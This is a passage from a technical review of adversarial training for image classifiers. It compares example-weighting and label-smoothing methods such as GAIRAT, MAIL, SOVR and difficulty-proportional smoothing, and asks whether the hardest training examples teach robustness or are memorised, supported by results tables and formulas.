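Kanai and colleagues measured how weighting changed the logit margins of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. After plain adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18, the histogram of margins had two peaks, one for easy examples with wide margins and one for difficult examples with margins near zero. After training with GAIRAT or MAIL, the histogram had a single sharp peak near zero. Weighting had narrowed the margins of the easy examples without widening those of the difficult ones.

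The reason may be that MAIL gives an example almost no weight once its margin is wide. Nothing then widens the margin further, and updates for other examples can narrow it again.

The next table shows the average logit margin on attacked training images and the accuracy on test images under three attacks. One of these attacks, SPSA, does not need gradients because it estimates the direction of attack by comparing the network's outputs at slightly different inputs.

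| Training method | Average logit margin | PGD-100 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.66 | 52.5% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Entropy weighting | 2.25 | 52.3% | 56.8% | 48.2% |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| Max-margin | −0.56 | 51.6% | 56.3% | 37.2% |

GAIRAT did best under PGD, almost ten points ahead of plain training, but was ten points behind it under AutoAttack. SPSA normally finds fewer adversarial inputs than PGD because it has less information. It did find fewer on the plain network, but not on GAIRAT or MAIL, which is a clear sign that PGD was using misleading gradients on those two. GAIRAT and MAIL also had the smallest loss gradients of the methods Kanai and colleagues compared.

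Misleading gradients explain GAIRAT's high scores under PGD, but not its results under AutoAttack, whose successes are real inputs that the network misclassifies. AutoAttack showed that at least 62.3% of test images were either already misclassified by the GAIRAT network or had such an input within the perturbation budget, compared with at least 52.0% for the plain network. This difference is strong evidence that GAIRAT's decision boundary lies closer to many images than the plain network's does.

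Logit margins alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can have small logits and still keep its boundary far from the examples. Kanai and colleagues therefore also compared each margin with the local slope of the logits. Under most of the weighting methods, more examples had margins too narrow for their slopes than under plain training, so flatter logits did not make up for the narrow margins.

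The losses also appeared on other data. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT was 3.9 points behind plain training on CIFAR-100 and 8.0 points behind on SVHN, while MAIL was 7.0 and 4.4 points behind. On SVHN, MART and entropy weighting beat plain training by 1.3 and 2.0 points, and their average logit margins were wider.

The results for entropy weighting fit the derivation, since its weights ignore the label, but its minimum weight could also explain them. Entropy weighting multiplies each example's loss by one plus a normalised weight, so no example gets less than its ordinary weight. MART also keeps an unweighted loss on every example, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL can reduce an example's weight almost to zero. Kanai and colleagues did not test label dependence and minimum weights separately, so either could account for the difference.

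### Where the boundary lies at different distances

AutoAttack results at a single budget show how many images lie within that distance of the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues, who studied how the boundary moves during training, tested their networks at several budgets. Subtracting the accuracy at one budget from the accuracy at the next smaller one gives the share of images whose distance to the boundary falls between the two. The table gives these shares for their WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

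| Training method | Misclassified when clean | Boundary within 4/255 | Between 4/255 and 8/255 | Between 8/255 and 16/255 | Beyond 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 16.1% |
| GAIRAT | 13.4% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% |
| TRADES | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 32.7% | 21.6% |
| TRADES with MAIL | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| DyART | 14.5% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 33.9% | 20.8% |

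With GAIRAT, more images had the decision boundary within 4/255 than with plain training, and fewer had it beyond 16/255. MAIL shifted the TRADES results in the same direction, but less. If weighting simply moved the boundary closer to easy examples and farther from difficult ones, fewer images would have it very close to them. A few images did gain, since both methods classified slightly more clean images correctly than their baselines. These results are for test images, while the weights act on training images, but Kanai and colleagues saw narrower margins in the training data too.

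Xu and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by looking at single updates. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an example as the rate at which the distance between them grows:

$$s=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat{x},\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat{x},\theta)\|_1}$$

Here x̂ is the point on the boundary closest to the example, φ is the logit margin for the example's class, and θ′ is the direction in which training moves the network's weights. The numerator is how fast the update raises this margin at x̂, and the denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input. If an update raises the margin at x̂ by 0.1 and the slope is 50, the boundary moves about 0.002 away from the example, or half of 1/255.

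All the examples share the same network weights, so one update moves the decision boundary relative to every example at once. An update that helps one example can have a negative speed for another, meaning that the boundary moves closer to it. Xu and colleagues found this for more than a quarter of the vulnerable examples in the two networks they tested, even with plain adversarial training. Conflicts between examples therefore occur even without weighting, but weighting examples changes which ones benefit.

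Their own method, DyART, tries to resolve the conflicts in favour of the examples closest to the boundary. It measures the distance R directly instead of relying on confidence, and minimises a cost that falls as R grows:

$$h(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}\quad\text{for } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

The loss falls fastest where R is small, so widening a narrow gap lowers it more than widening a large one. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and r_0 = 16/255. Apart from an adjustment for the slope, these settings give an example on the boundary only about 1.2 times the influence of one just inside the 16/255 limit. GAIRAT and MAIL weight examples far more unevenly. DyART also trains on all the clean examples with equal weight.

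In a network with no robustness, one update of plain adversarial training moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the correctly classified examples within 4/255 of it. With one DyART update instead, the figure was 15.3%. This comparison used only one batch, but after full training, DyART also had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 54.69% compared with 53.20% for plain training and 54.28% for TRADES. Favouring vulnerable examples can therefore help when the program measures vulnerability well and does not neglect the other examples. DyART uses a 20-step search for the nearest boundary point instead of a ten-step attack.

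### Weights based on one attack

GAIRAT is also weak because an example's vulnerability depends on the attack. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) identified the 20% of CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to ordinary PGD and the 20% most vulnerable to C&W, its logit-based version. The two sets differed considerably. An image that looked safe under PGD could be among the easiest to attack with C&W, but GAIRAT would have given it a low weight. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images weights below 0.2.

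Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks every example with both PGD and C&W. It gives each attacked version its own weight:

$$\omega=2\sqrt{1-V}$$

V is the true-class probability in the PGD version and the probability margin in the C&W version. If an example's two weights add up to less than 0.1, the program makes up the difference with a loss on the clean image, so that no example drops out of training.

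Gao and colleagues describe this as weighting within each group of attacked versions instead of across examples, but the formula still gives different examples different weights. A PGD version with a true-class probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.45, and one with a probability of 0.25 gets 1.73. The important change may be the smaller spread in weights, which is about a factor of four here but can be a factor of thousands in MAIL.

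The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

LRAT gained almost two points under PGD and less than one under C&W, the two attacks used in training. Under AutoAttack it did no better than plain training, and on SVHN the two methods differed by only 0.2 points. The gentler weights prevented the damage that GAIRAT caused but did not improve robustness to a wider set of attacks. LRAT also attacks every example twice, which roughly doubles the computation for attacks.

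When Gao and colleagues left out the minimum weight, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 47.80%. A version that made up the minimum with the PGD loss instead of the clean loss reached 48.90%, slightly above plain training. This supports the idea that neglected examples matter. But the size of the effect is puzzling, because the minimum should rarely apply. With two classes and the same output under both attacks, it would apply only to examples with a true-class probability above 0.9996.

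GAIRAT's result of 32.57% is about five points lower than what Kanai and colleagues obtained with a similar network. Xu and colleagues measured 38.16% with a larger network. The exact figures depend on the training recipe, but GAIRAT was at least ten points behind plain training under AutoAttack with each of these three CIFAR-10 networks. Gao and colleagues reported a gap of only 1.6 points for a WideResNet-32-10, but GAIRAT's AutoAttack figure there is identical to its C&W figure, so it may be a misprint.

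### Favouring difficult examples with a different loss

Kanai and colleagues concluded that weighting was the wrong way to emphasise difficult examples, not that the emphasis itself was wrong. They proposed changing the loss for these examples instead. Their one-vs-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\ln(1+e^{z_k})$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. The one-vs-rest loss also pushes the true class's logit above zero and the others below zero. For any set of logits, this loss is at least as large as cross-entropy.

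To compare the two losses, Kanai and colleagues analysed a single example whose logits start at zero and move directly downhill on the loss. After a long training time t, the logit margins are approximately

$$m_{\text{CE}}\approx\ln\big(Kwt+1-(K-1)\ln(K-1)\big),\qquad m_{\text{OVR}}\approx 2\ln(wt+1)$$

With K = 10 classes, training time t = 1,000 and a loss weight of w = 1, cross-entropy gives a margin of 9.2. Multiplying the weight by ten raises the margin only to 11.5, because the weight acts inside the logarithm and has the same effect as training ten times longer. The one-vs-rest loss reaches 13.8 with no extra weight. In real adversarial training, the average margin with the one-vs-rest loss was 1.56 to 1.87 times the average with cross-entropy, not far from the theoretical limit of 2.

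Rescaling the logits can widen the logit margin without moving the decision boundary, so a wider margin does not necessarily mean the boundary has moved. The formula explains why weights are a poor way to widen margins, but testing whether the network is more robust requires strong attacks.

The full method, switching one-vs-rest (SOVR), works on each batch as follows:

1. Attack every example with PGD.
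2. Rank the attacked examples by logit margin.
3. Apply the one-vs-rest loss, multiplied by a constant λ, to those with the smallest margins.
4. Apply ordinary cross-entropy to the rest and update the network.

With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the program switched the loss for 40% of each batch and used λ = 0.4. When all ten logits are zero, the switched loss is 0.4 × 6.93 = 2.77, compared with 2.30 for cross-entropy. Difficult examples therefore do not get a much larger loss, and easy ones keep their ordinary weight. The ranking takes almost no extra time, but the method does not make training faster because the program still attacks every example.

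SOVR raised the average logit margin on attacked training images from 3.66 to 4.34. The histogram kept its peak of easy examples with wide margins, and the peak grew because some difficult examples moved into it. The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, including results for SOVR combined with TRADES.

| Dataset and network | Plain | SOVR | TRADES | TRADES with SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
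| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 23.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 45.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 49.9% |

Under AutoAttack, SOVR beat plain training in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. But under PGD-100, it was 1.6 points behind plain training on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. Researchers who tested only with PGD would have chosen GAIRAT, which scored 11 points higher than SOVR, even though SOVR resists AutoAttack better.

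The gains are small enough for tuning to matter. Kanai and colleagues searched for good values of λ and the switched share for SOVR, but ran GAIRAT and MAIL with the settings from their original code. However, they reported that SOVR was at least as robust as plain training at every value they tried. Switching the loss for every example was worse than switching it for 40%, because the gap between training and test robustness grew. This supports concentrating on difficult examples, though the improvement is far smaller than the gains weighting appeared to give under PGD.

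### Whether the effect of weights fades

Weighting examples may also stop affecting the decision boundary if training lasts long enough. Byrd and Lipton trained a network without regularisation to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect.

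The networks also learned similar decision boundaries. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weighting made no more difference than changing the starting point. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded in a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases.

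A theorem about linear classifiers helps explain why the effect of example weights can fade during training. If a straight boundary can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary with the widest possible margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect also fades in deep networks that can separate the training data.

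This agrees with the derivation at the start. If every input has only one possible label, η is 1 for that label and any positive weight cancels, so weights can affect only the path that training takes.

The effect may not fade in adversarial training. It would fade only if the network classified every attacked training image correctly, which networks rarely do. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored part of the effect. Kanai and colleagues used an L2 penalty in all their main experiments, and their networks normally include batch normalisation. Many adversarial training programs stop early to avoid robust overfitting, which leaves less time for the effect to disappear. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training length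 is limited, the effect of weights on generalisation depends partly on how they change the margin.

Byrd and Lipton kept each class's weight fixed, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL recompute each example's weight as the network changes, so an example loses influence as soon as its margin grows. Theory for fixed weights does not cover this feedback between the weights and the network.

Kanai and colleagues plotted histograms of the margins on CIFAR-10 for GAIRAT, whose weights took effect after 50 epochs. When training ended at epoch 200, the margins were still concentrated near zero, so the effect had not faded after 150 epochs of weighting.

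Even where the effect of weighting examples fades, removing examples can have a lasting effect. Suppose class A has examples at positions 0 and 2 on a line, and class B has one at position 6. The boundary with the widest margin is at 4, whatever positive weights the examples have. If the program removes the example at 0, the boundary stays at 4. If it removes the one at 2 instead, the boundary moves to 3, closer to the removed example. On perfectly separable data, a program can therefore drop confidently classified examples without shifting the final boundary, but dropping the low-confidence ones next to the boundary shifts it.

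## Whether the hardest examples teach robustness or are memorised

Removing low-confidence examples can shift the decision boundary, but this does harm only if those examples would have helped the network with new inputs. Some may not help, because a network can fit a blurred or mislabelled picture by memorising details that are of no use for any other picture. The two camps disagree most about the examples that a network gets wrong for most of training. One expects the network to learn the most from them, while the other expects it to memorise them.

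### Removing the hardest examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained WideResNet-28-10 networks without either the 10,000 hardest images or the 10,000 easiest, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which adapts its random starting points and drops images that seem too hard to attack.

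| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy by two points, so the network still needed examples it had learned early.

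When Lee and colleagues removed between 0 and 35% of the examples, hardest first, robust accuracy rose until the share removed reached about 20% and then declined. This turning point changed with the perturbation budget. The next table shows robust accuracy under A³ when they removed the hardest 10%.

| Budget | Plain, all data | Plain, hardest 10% removed | TRADES, all data | TRADES, hardest 10% removed |
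|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.08% | 54.64% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 73.50% | 73.32% |
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.29% | 83.69% |

All these changes are smaller than one percentage point, and removing the examples did slight harm at the smallest perturbation budget. Under PGD, removal lowered robust accuracy even at 8/255, from 56.44% to 56.18% with plain training.

Part of the gain may come from changing the mix of classes. The hardest pictures come disproportionately from a few classes, so removing them leaves fewer examples of those classes. With TRADES, Lee and colleagues also removed the hardest 10% of each class separately, and the gain almost disappeared. Robust accuracy was between 53.97% and 54.22%, depending on how they measured difficulty, compared with 54.08% for training on all the data. If the hardest pictures were harmful in themselves, removing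 them evenly from every class should have helped too.

### Signs of memorisation

To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest pictures, then attacked both networks on those 5,000. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy, and the second scored 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest pictures, the network that had not trained on them still classified many correctly under attack.

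The 0% follows largely from the choice of pictures, which are those a network gets wrong for most of training, even when it trains on them and they are not attacked. A network that has never seen them will almost certainly fail when they are attacked. Removing 5,000 pictures at once also removes similar pictures that could have helped. A network might learn to recognise a cat in an unusual pose from ten other cats in that pose, but not if all eleven are among those removed. Leaving out one picture at a time would avoid this problem but require training a separate network for every picture.

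Training on the hard pictures alone is more informative. Lee and colleagues trained networks on either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest pictures and tested them on new ones.

| Budget | Clean, trained on easiest | Clean, trained on hardest | Robust (A³), trained on easiest | Robust (A³), trained on hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.46% | 77.60% | not tested | not tested |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% | 62.00% | 22.54% |
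| 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the hardest pictures were almost as useful as the easiest, so most of them must have usable labels. In adversarial training at 8/255, the network trained on the hardest pictures did worse than random guessing (10%). At 2/255, its robust accuracy was more than twice the chance level, so the hard pictures teach some robustness, but only against small perturbations.

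*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found the same failure with a ResNet-18. They ranked examples by average loss under attack over all training epochs and took equal numbers from each class, so an uneven mix of classes cannot explain the result. Changing the optimiser and the learning rate did not raise robust accuracy clearly above 10%, and training for 600 epochs instead of 200 still led to severe overfitting. Many of the very hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

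These failures show that a network cannot learn robustness from hard examples alone, but such examples might still help a network that also trains on easier ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the 5,000 hardest pictures random labels and leaving the other 45,000 unchanged. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy under A³ was 45.67%, compared with 46.07% with the original labels, and clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Correct labels on the hardest pictures had therefore added much to clean accuracy but almost nothing to final robustness. Removing those pictures raised final robust accuracy to 48.81%.

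### The drop in the learning rate and robust overfitting

The network trained on all the data for 200 epochs ended with robust accuracy of 46.07%, well below the 51.80% in the earlier comparison. Robust overfitting probably explains much of the difference, and the timing of the fall in robust test accuracy fits memorisation. In the 200-epoch runs, Lee and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 100. Before then, the network resisted attacks on few of the 10,000 hardest training pictures. Afterwards, its robust accuracy rose on those pictures but fell rapidly on test pictures. Its accuracy on the easiest training pictures hardly changed. The pattern was stronger with larger budgets, and test accuracy fell only marginally in ordinary training.

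A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which lets the network fit details of individual pictures that larger updates would keep overwriting. To track this, Liu and colleagues divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell early. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the harder groups, while the error on attacked test pictures rose. A network trained on only the 10,000 easiest pictures showed no robust overfitting, but one trained on 10,000 random pictures did.

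GAIRAT's designers gave the opposite explanation, that robust overfitting results from too much training on examples the network has already learned. If they were right, emphasising easy examples should make robust overfitting worse. But Ge and colleagues found in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* that stronger robustness training on the easiest examples reduced the overfitting.

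The timing alone does not prove that memorisation causes the decline, because a lower learning rate affects how the network fits every example. Removing hard examples gives better evidence, but it matters when the removal starts. When Lee and colleagues varied the share removed, they first trained on all the data for 90 epochs, so the network had already learned what it could from the hard examples at a high learning rate.

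Liu and colleagues instead trained networks from the start on larger and larger subsets, adding the easiest examples first. The final networks did not always improve as harder examples were added. But when the team used validation data to choose the best epoch, networks trained on more data were more robust on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The two results are compatible if hard examples help while the learning rate is high and become harmful once the network starts to memorise them. Leaving them out from the start would then lose that benefit, and stopping early would avoid much of the harm.

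### A model in which hard examples have nothing robust to teach

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a two-class problem with labels y of +1 or −1. Every input has one robust feature, many weak features and one memorisation feature. The table shows their average values.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | ηy | 0 | 0 |
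| Weak | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation | 0 | ηy | βηy |

An attack can move each feature by ε, which is larger than βη but smaller than η. It can therefore reverse the average value of a weak feature but not that of a robust one. Adversarial training responds by giving the weak features no weight. With m normal and n hard examples, it divides the weight between the other two features:

$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{memorisation}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

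Adding hard examples thus moves weight from the robust feature to one that is strong only in training. If b is the classifier's bias, a constant that it adds before choosing a class, its robust accuracy on new normal examples is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\Big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the number of hard examples increases, g grows in magnitude and robust accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy on new hard examples also falls.

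This result depends heavily on the assumption that hard examples have no robust feature, so a model can learn nothing from them that would survive an attack. The 22.54% robust accuracy at 2/255 suggests that real hard examples have robust features, though weaker ones. Lee and colleagues accept that normal and hard examples may not be separate groups in real data, and cite the decline beyond 20% removal as a sign of this.

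The proof also assumes that b is not zero. If b is zero, so is g, and robust accuracy is Φ(η − ε) however many hard examples there are. The two classes are symmetric in this model, so a well-trained classifier should not favour either. Even with a bias, the effect can be as small as a fall in robust accuracy from 81.2% to 81.1%, which happens when η − ε = 1, b = 0.5 and a fifth of the examples are hard. The model shows how memorisation could do harm, but it does not explain the size of the measured gains.

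Liu and colleagues make a milder assumption in their own model. All examples have the same useful feature, and it is weaker in hard ones. Let r_k be its strength in group k, p_k that group's share of the test data, and r_l its strength in the group used for training. The expected robust error of a linear classifier is then

$$R=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(\varepsilon-r_k\,g(r_l)\big)$$

In this formula, g measures how well the classifier's direction matches the true one, and it increases with r_l. For test examples with r_k = 2, suppose training on easy examples gives g = 0.9 and training on hard ones gives 0.5. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 15.9%. With ε = 0.5, they are 9.7% and 30.9%, so the attack widens the gap from 12 to 21 percentage points.

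Their measurements on real networks agree with the theorem. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the estimated upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input was 39 times as high after training on the hardest 10,000 pictures as after training on the easiest. But both the theorem and the measurements compare training on hard examples with training on easy ones, so neither shows that adding hard examples to easy ones lowers robustness.

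### Softer labels for harder examples

Since the best share to remove depends on the data and the budget, Lee and colleagues looked for a method without a cutoff. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing keeps every example but makes the labels of hard ones less certain:

1. Train adversarially for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean picture.
2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest picture and 1 for the hardest.
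3. Give the correct class a target probability of t = 1 − (1 − λ)s and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new targets.

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the easiest picture keeps a target of 1 for the correct class. A picture with s = 0.5 gets a target of 0.75 for the correct class and about 0.03 for each of the others, and the hardest gets 0.5 and about 0.06. When the network gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit has size |t − p|, where t is the target. Training on an ordinary label therefore keeps raising p towards 1, which the network may achieve on a hard picture only by memorising it, whereas training on a target of 0.5 stops raising p once it reaches 0.5.

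The next table gives robust accuracy under A³ for plain adversarial training at 8/255. The equal smoothing column gives results for training with every label softened by the same amount, with roughly the same average softening on most datasets. STL-10 is a small dataset of larger pictures in ten classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing | Difficulty-proportional smoothing |
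|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Difficulty-proportional smoothing did best on every dataset and left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged at 87.13%. With TRADES, it raised robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The comparison with equal smoothing suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing which labels to smooth.

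The choice of attack affects the results most on SVHN. With plain training, robust accuracy on SVHN rose by almost 24 points under PGD, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but by only 6.8 points under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking, in which PGD fails because the gradients are misleading. On CIFAR-10, the gains under the two attacks were almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.2 points.

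Reducing the weight of hard examples also helped, but less. When Lee and colleagues used the same difficulty scores to shrink each example's loss, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy was 53.20% and clean accuracy fell to 86.10%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference in a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Weighting examples by their true-class probability under attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%, while mixing each label with an average of the network's past outputs raised it to 51.17%.

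When Lee and colleagues tried Liu and colleagues' weighting in standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell to 21.93%. This may be because the weight depends on the network's current output. An example with a low probability gets a low weight, so the network has little chance to learn it and the probability stays low. Lee and colleagues' difficulty score avoids this loop because it stays fixed after 90 epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

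They also try to prove that the smoothing should be proportional to difficulty, but their proof does not support that conclusion. The quantity they minimise is linear in the target probabilities, which must lie between 0.5 and 1 in their two-class model. A linear function reaches its minimum at an end of the allowed range, so each example should get either its full label (1) or an uninformative one (0.5), which is a cutoff much like removal. The evidence for gradual smoothing is therefore experimental.

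### Less robustness training for low-confidence examples

Ge and colleagues also keep the hard examples but change what the network has to learn from them. They divide examples by robustness confidence, their moving average of the true-class probability under attack. TRADES suits their purpose because its loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and for robustness:

$$\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda_{\text{rob}}\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

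The usual settings are 1 and 6. Ge and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then changed one setting after epoch 50 for the 30% of examples with the lowest or the highest robustness confidence. They measured robustness on test data:

- **More weight on clean accuracy for low-confidence examples** (1.5 instead of 1) raised clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting.
- **Less weight on clean accuracy for low-confidence examples** (0.5) reduced overfitting but cost much clean accuracy.
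- **Less weight on robustness** gave a better exchange when they applied it to low-confidence examples, with more clean accuracy gained for less robustness lost.
- **More weight on robustness** gave a better exchange when they applied it to high-confidence examples.

The last two comparisons are rough because Ge and colleagues made much larger changes for the high-confidence examples, up to 18 and down to 1, than for the low-confidence ones, where they used 8 and 4.

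Their method turns these findings into a rule. It ranks all M examples from lowest to highest robustness confidence and sets the robustness weight by rank:

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_{\min}+\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}\,(\text{rank}_i-1)$$

When weights range from 1 to 15, the least confident example gets 1, the middle one 8 and the most confident 15. This is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT and MAIL. But a hard example keeps its full clean loss, so training on it can still improve clean accuracy. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20 than fixed weights did.

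For single-step training, Ge and colleagues use the same ranking to adjust the size of the attack step. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of GradAlign, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, from 38.41% to 40.58%. Clean accuracy rose by half a point. With the single-step method of Wong and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. Wong's original method collapsed to zero robust accuracy during 100 epochs of training, so its figures come from before the collapse. The modified version remained stable.

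### Telling boundary examples from persistent errors

The difficulty scores in these studies summarise many epochs, whereas BulletTrain, margin sampling and MAIL use the network's output at one moment. The distinction matters most after the learning rate drops. Suppose three pictures have these histories:

| Picture | Share of the first 90 epochs misclassified | Clean probability margin at epoch 110 |
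|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.05 |
| B | 95% | −0.60 |
| C | 95% | 0.05 |

Picture A is probably a boundary example, which the network learned early but still classifies with little confidence. B is a persistent error, and so was C until the network began to memorise it. BulletTrain gives no attack steps to misclassified pictures, so it would not attack B. It would treat A and C alike, probably giving both the full attack. Margin sampling would also favour A and C equally if their logit margins matched. Once the network starts to memorise persistent errors, the sign of the margin no longer separates them from boundary examples, and this is when the distinction matters most for robust overfitting.

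A rule that favours low confidence therefore needs a record of past errors as well as the current margin. It could apply the full attack to pictures with narrow margins and few past errors, and use softer labels or weaker robustness training for those with many. None of the three studies tested this combination. BulletTrain already runs every clean picture through the network, so counting errors would take no extra passes. A short record may be enough. When Lee and colleagues measured difficulty over 10 epochs instead of 90, their smoothing still reached 53.34%, keeping about 70% of the gain over ordinary labels.

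Training only on the clean versions of persistent errors is riskier than leaving them out. In the MART experiments, robustness fell drastically when misclassified pictures were left unattacked, whereas Lee and colleagues saw a small gain when they removed hard pictures altogether. The two groups chose their pictures differently, which may explain the different results. Another possible reason, based on Lee and colleagues' model, is that training on clean hard pictures encourages the network to use weak features, which an attack can reverse. Friendly adversarial training still attacks misclassified pictures in its later stages, but for only one or two steps.

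An example's measured difficulty also depends on whether the pictures are clean or attacked. Liu and colleagues ranked examples by difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and an example's position changed by 0.17 on average when they used attacked pictures instead of clean ones. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. A picture can be easy when clean and among the hardest under attack, so counting errors on clean pictures would miss it.

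Selecting examples can also distort the record of how difficult they are. When Lee and colleagues added their smoothing to MART, robust accuracy rose from 52.19% to 52.84% with difficulty scores from MART itself and to 53.20% with scores from a separate TRADES network. They suspect that MART's scores are biased because it already weights examples by confidence. A similar bias may arise when a program stops attacking a picture, because later errors on that picture partly reflect the lack of attacks on it during training. Recording errors during an initial period in which every picture gets the same attack would avoid this, but would delay any saving in computation.
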